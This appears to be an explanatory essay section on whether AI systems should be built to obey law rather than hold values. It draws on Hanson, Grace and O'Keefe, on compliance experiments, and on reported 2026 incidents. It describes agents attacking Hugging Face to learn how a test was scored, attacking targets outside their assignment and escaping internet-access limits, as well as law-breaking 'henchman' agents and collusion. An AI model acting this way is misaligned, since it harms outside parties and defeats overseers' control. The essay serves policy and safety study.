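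The mix of government revenue matters more than the total. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rich democracy's reliance on corporate taxes could rise towards Norway's reliance on oil without harm if the government kept spending on its citizens. If revenue grew while spending on schools and health fell, the country would resemble the worse oil states. Rising rents and energy bills would matter most for households that live on investments or public payments, because their small share might no longer be enough.

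## Whether obeying the law is itself a goal that must be built in

Property, taxes and public rules protect people only if the AIs around them follow those rules. Hanson's last premise is that making AIs law-abiding is easier than giving them the right values. A reader commenting on "Prefer Law to Values" objected that if builders can make robots value obedience to the law, there is no obvious reason not to give them other values too, such as non-violence. Conversely, if builders can't control what robots value, they can't count on making them respect the law either.

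Hanson's own examples are open to this objection. In the same post, he wrote that people coordinate to raise children to be law-abiding, while wild animals do not obey the law and are hard to work with. But children learn to follow rules mostly from adults who shape what they want, long before any court could punish them.

A defender of Hanson could answer that penalties make even a selfish agent comply. They could also answer that outsiders can check whether an act is legal more easily than whether it is good, or that people who disagree about values can still agree on a law. Only under the answer about penalties would respect for rules not have to be built into the AI.

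### Punishing an agent that can copy itself

Hanson argues in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that selfish creatures need only modestly more policing. If he is right, builders don't need to give AIs any special respect for law, because decent courts would make it in the AIs' own interest to obey.

A selfish agent gains by breaking a rule when

G > p × L

An AI that obeys the law only to avoid punishment will break it when the gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by what it would then lose. Suppose such an AI has $1 million and could make $50,000 by fraud, with a 25% chance of losing everything. The expected loss is $250,000, so it stays honest. But if it first divides the money equally among ten copies of itself, and a court can seize only what the guilty copy holds, the expected loss falls to $25,000 and the fraud becomes profitable. To deter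 it, the authorities would have to catch more than half of such frauds or treat all ten copies as one party.

Other penalties weaken in the same way. Prison has little effect on an agent if another copy of it is working outside, and neither does deletion if the agent has a backup. If an AI moves to computers abroad, a court needs help from another country.

Hanson knew that AIs could copy themselves and save backups. He also thought they might reveal the insides of their minds to prove they were honest or committed to a deal, which would make cheats easier to catch. But he noted that economists usually assume every deal is perfectly enforced unless they have reason to be more realistic, and AIs' ability to copy themselves is such a reason. The extra policing might be modest for AIs that run on registered computers under known owners, but it could be enormous for those that hold money under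 thousands of names.

It is also uncertain whether today's AI systems have the stable preferences that deterrence requires. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that there is too little evidence about AI behaviour to treat AI agents as the selfish agents of economics textbooks, and cites research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences at all.

At present a fine for an AI's offence falls on its owner or user. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI henchman" that such penalties might produce. It is loyal to the person it works for and breaks the law whenever that serves the person's interests, so it would avoid crimes that were likely to get that person into trouble. Unlike a human henchman, it would not fear prison or betray its employer for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable.

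O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. Hanson thought courts could manage a society of such bad men. O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident about AIs, because a capable agent may hide its offences and a company may arrange to have too little money to pay damages. Immunity rules also protect many government officials from being sued.

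Insurance may help less than Hanson hoped when he proposed it for AI developers. At the workshop described in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), some scholars pointed out that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies much more secure. Insurers can encourage care only if they can price the risk or reduce it, and they still have little data on AI.

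### What everyone else can check

In "Everyone else prefers laws to values", Katja Grace gives a better answer to the 2009 objection by asking who would be relying on the AI. Giving an AI all of human values may be the programmer's best protection, but everyone else would have to trust that the programmer was good and competent, with no easy way to check.

Grace compares AIs with companies, which are already somewhat more capable than any one person. A company paid to make cheap red paint may pollute a river because nobody paid it to keep the water clean. Governments respond with rules. An inspector can find out with some effort whether a factory gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly establish whether its break policy was close to the best possible by some agreed standard of human values. Grace thinks society could offer companies incentives to do good in general, but would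 have difficulty telling which of them had done it.

The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. If people can't predict what an AI with good values would do, they can't easily tell from its actions whether it has those values. They can check whether it follows a simple rule without understanding its reasoning. Builders may therefore be able to give an AI either kind of goal while outsiders can verify only obedience to the law, so the choice between law and values still matters.

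However, inspectors see only how an AI behaves now, so they can't tell an AI that obeys because it is being watched from one that would obey anyway. The difference matters only once the AI can escape punishment. Grace also limited her argument to a world in which no single agent becomes more powerful than the rest of society for a long time. She agreed that values would probably matter most if the first AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any influence.

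Grace acknowledged that people give something up by settling for law. Trading with the world economy already makes people much richer than they could be alone, but she asked readers to compare those gains with what they would have if the economy's "most heartfelt wish" were to please them. An AI that merely obeys the law could let its neighbours go hungry unless the law required it to help.

People may also find it easier to agree on laws than on values. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused some requests for pictures of white couples. Many critics concluded that the company had built its employees' politics into the product. Laws passed by an elected legislature have a better claim to obedience than a company's ethical views, and courts can settle disputes about what those laws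 mean, while ethics has no such procedure. This argument is strongest in a democracy with independent courts and much weaker where a ruler writes the laws alone.

O'Keefe had proposed an earlier version of the idea in a 2022 series of posts. In the comments under *Law-Following AI 1*, he bet that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. A commenter answered that if a law is obviously a good idea in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. The commenter had in mind an AI that already does what people want, and law would add little to such an AI. The case for law depends on the fact that nobody yet knows how to build that AI reliably or prove to others that they have.

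### A duty to build law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes work should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Within those limits, the agents would remain loyal to the people they serve. Earlier writers had imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can now read ordinary statutes and court decisions directly.

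The law would make the agents themselves "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. People would have duties as well, and these could apply to anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. For instance, if someone deploys an agent that does not follow the law, a legislature might make them pay for the harm it does, however careful they had been.

For government work, O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and require an agent to pass a test before anyone could deploy it. A would-be dictator now needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle, as Kulveit and colleagues also feared. Agents that refused illegal orders would preserve some of it. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure which private uses should require advance approval. They also suggest that courts could cancel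 contracts that AI henchmen induced people to sign, and that government agents could refuse to deal with agents without a certificate of lawfulness.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of the 2009 objection. They treat obedience to law as one form of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems keep to the limits people set. They say present training methods cannot guarantee it, so even an honest owner who wants a lawful agent may not get one. Most of their reasons for preferring law to ethics are about what to train for and how to recognise success. They give much less reason to think that training will produce lawful agents more reliably than ethical ones.

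Several difficulties come from the law itself:

- **Vague law.** An agent might predict how a court would rule, but it must not count on bribing the judge, and many rules that bind governments never reach a court. If it relied on its own reading instead, it might reach a strange conclusion and act on it. Vague standards may be more manageable than they look. According to the workshop report, language models judge whether a precaution was reasonable much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common it is than to what it costs.

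- **Disputed law.** Someone has to decide whether the agent should follow the literal words of a statute or its purpose, and then millions of agents might apply that choice at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change the conduct of all of them.

- **Law that nobody expected to be enforced strictly.** People dislike perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced privacy rules effects that legislators never intended.

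- **Bad law.** The law sometimes requires people to do wrong, and some disobedience helps legal systems improve. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore put most weight on basic criminal, constitutional and injury law. But choosing which laws matter most is itself a judgement about values.

Participants at the workshop also doubted that AIs could have duties without any rights. A fair hearing on whether an AI had broken the law might require giving it a lawyer and a right of appeal. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looked for existing legal models for such an entity, including one in Spanish law.

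A perfectly law-following AI could still endanger people by changing the law. If human property rights block one of its goals, it has reason to lobby for new laws that would let it take the property legally. Hanson noticed the same danger in immigrants who might vote to overturn the law. An AI trained to obey whatever the legislature enacts would carry out an expropriation as readily as it had respected the owners' rights before. Training it to resist such a law would mean giving it a value that ranks above obedience.

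### What current models do with a rule

Knowing the law is no longer the main obstacle. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was earning some A+ grades on law school exams, according to the workshop report. Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents act on what they know. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski and Ibrahim (2025) give agents harmless requests that the agents could carry out legally or illegally, then compare each action with a checklist based on European legislation. The method supports Grace's claim that outsiders can check whether agents follow rules, at least when they can see everything the agent does. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put task performance ahead of the limits set by American copyright law.

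Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how penalties affect this choice. They had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants for a company that wanted to keep costs down. An environmental rule covered purchases above $1,000 and favoured suppliers with a particular certificate. Each model had to recommend one of five toner cartridge suppliers. The cheapest charged $2,800, had no certificate and delivered in two days. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, took seven days and offered lower quality.

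Across the experiments, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. The wording of the rule and the size of the fine both affected compliance. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of trials in which each chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Rule stated as a command, no fine mentioned | Same command, small fine unlikely | Rule described as optional, large fine likely |
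|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |

The small fine was $2,400, equal to the extra cost of the cheapest certified supplier, and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule saved money on average. Seven of the twelve models were less likely to comply when told about this fine than when given only the command. Okamoto and colleagues describe a substantial fall in compliance across all the models, but in this comparison the other five did not change. Similarly, in a well-known study of daycare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

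The models were not consistently Holmes's bad men either. With the large fine of $7,200, buying from an uncertified supplier would cost the company more on average if the chance of paying the fine was above one in three. Yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in only 18% of the trials with that fine. It seems to have responded more to the statement that the rule was optional than to the expected cost. An economy that relied on penalties would have trouble with agents like this, because raising the fine might not change what they do.

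Okamoto and colleagues also found that a manager's permission or pressure from an employee could make a compliant assistant break the rule. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning, and they usually explained why they were setting it aside. That openness would help an auditor, though the assistant had no reason to hide anything from the company it was trying to save money for.

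Most of the twelve models were open-weight, so the most capable systems might behave differently. The fines also fell on the imaginary company, so the experiment shows more about how well an agent protects its employer from penalties, which is the henchman's problem, than about how it would protect its own property.

### A market with and without a referee

Fines worked much better in an experiment on price collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms over many rounds. In each round, both firms decided how much of several products to make, and a product's price fell as their total output of it rose. Two such firms can earn more by dividing the products between them. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models learned to do this without being told to collude and without talking to each other.

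The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. The first placed no restriction on collusion. The second gave the models a written constitution that prohibited it. In the third, software checked the market results for signs of collusion, imposed sanctions announced beforehand in a public rulebook, and kept a permanent record of the cases. The software never changed the firms' decisions directly, so any improvement had to come from how the models responded to the rules and sanctions.

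Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without restrictions (about 45) and in 5.6% of those with enforced sanctions (about 5). The written prohibition did not reliably reduce it. The runs covered six pairings, three of them between different models, so the result does not depend on a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

This is the most direct support for Hanson in recent experiments. Telling the models to obey the law did not make them do so, but they mostly kept the rule when breaking it had consequences. Deterrence theory would also predict the contrast with the purchasing assistants, which faced a small fine and little chance of an audit. In the inequality above, p was low for them and high for the colluding firms.

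The referee had advantages that no real regulator has. It could see the whole market, nobody could bribe it, and the firms could not take control of it or move their business elsewhere. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on institutions rather than each agent's preferences. Their result supports this for agents that remain weaker than the enforcer. An agent that could disable the referee would be in the position Yudkowsky described in 2008.

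### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Its investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. That fits the goals view, since the agents used another company's systems to pursue a test score, and rules against breaking into computers did not stop them. The count alone does not show whether the other 500 or so refused or simply never took part.

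Britain's AI Security Institute found a related problem in a simulation. According to a September report in The Next Web, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards for the test. Some of the difference may reflect skill, because a weaker model could attempt the same attack and fail. Even so, the more capable model was not safer in this test. Later in September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

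Human institutions did respond. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to the dates in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and let outside investigators publish their findings, and a US senator opened an inquiry. The shelved release also shows that a company can act on a bad test result before it releases a model. These steps support a modest version of the institutional view, in which disclosure, investigation and the fear of liability change what developers do. They did not prevent another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models.

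All of this pressure fell on OpenAI. The agents owned nothing, had signed no contracts and faced no fines, so L in the inequality was close to zero and any gain made breaking a rule worthwhile. Hanson's claim is about selfish agents with something to lose, so the incidents do not test it directly. They are stronger evidence about the other way to make AIs law-abiding, which is to train them to respect limits whether or not anyone can punish them. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to succeed at this training, but by September 2026 it still could not do it reliably enough to release its newest model.
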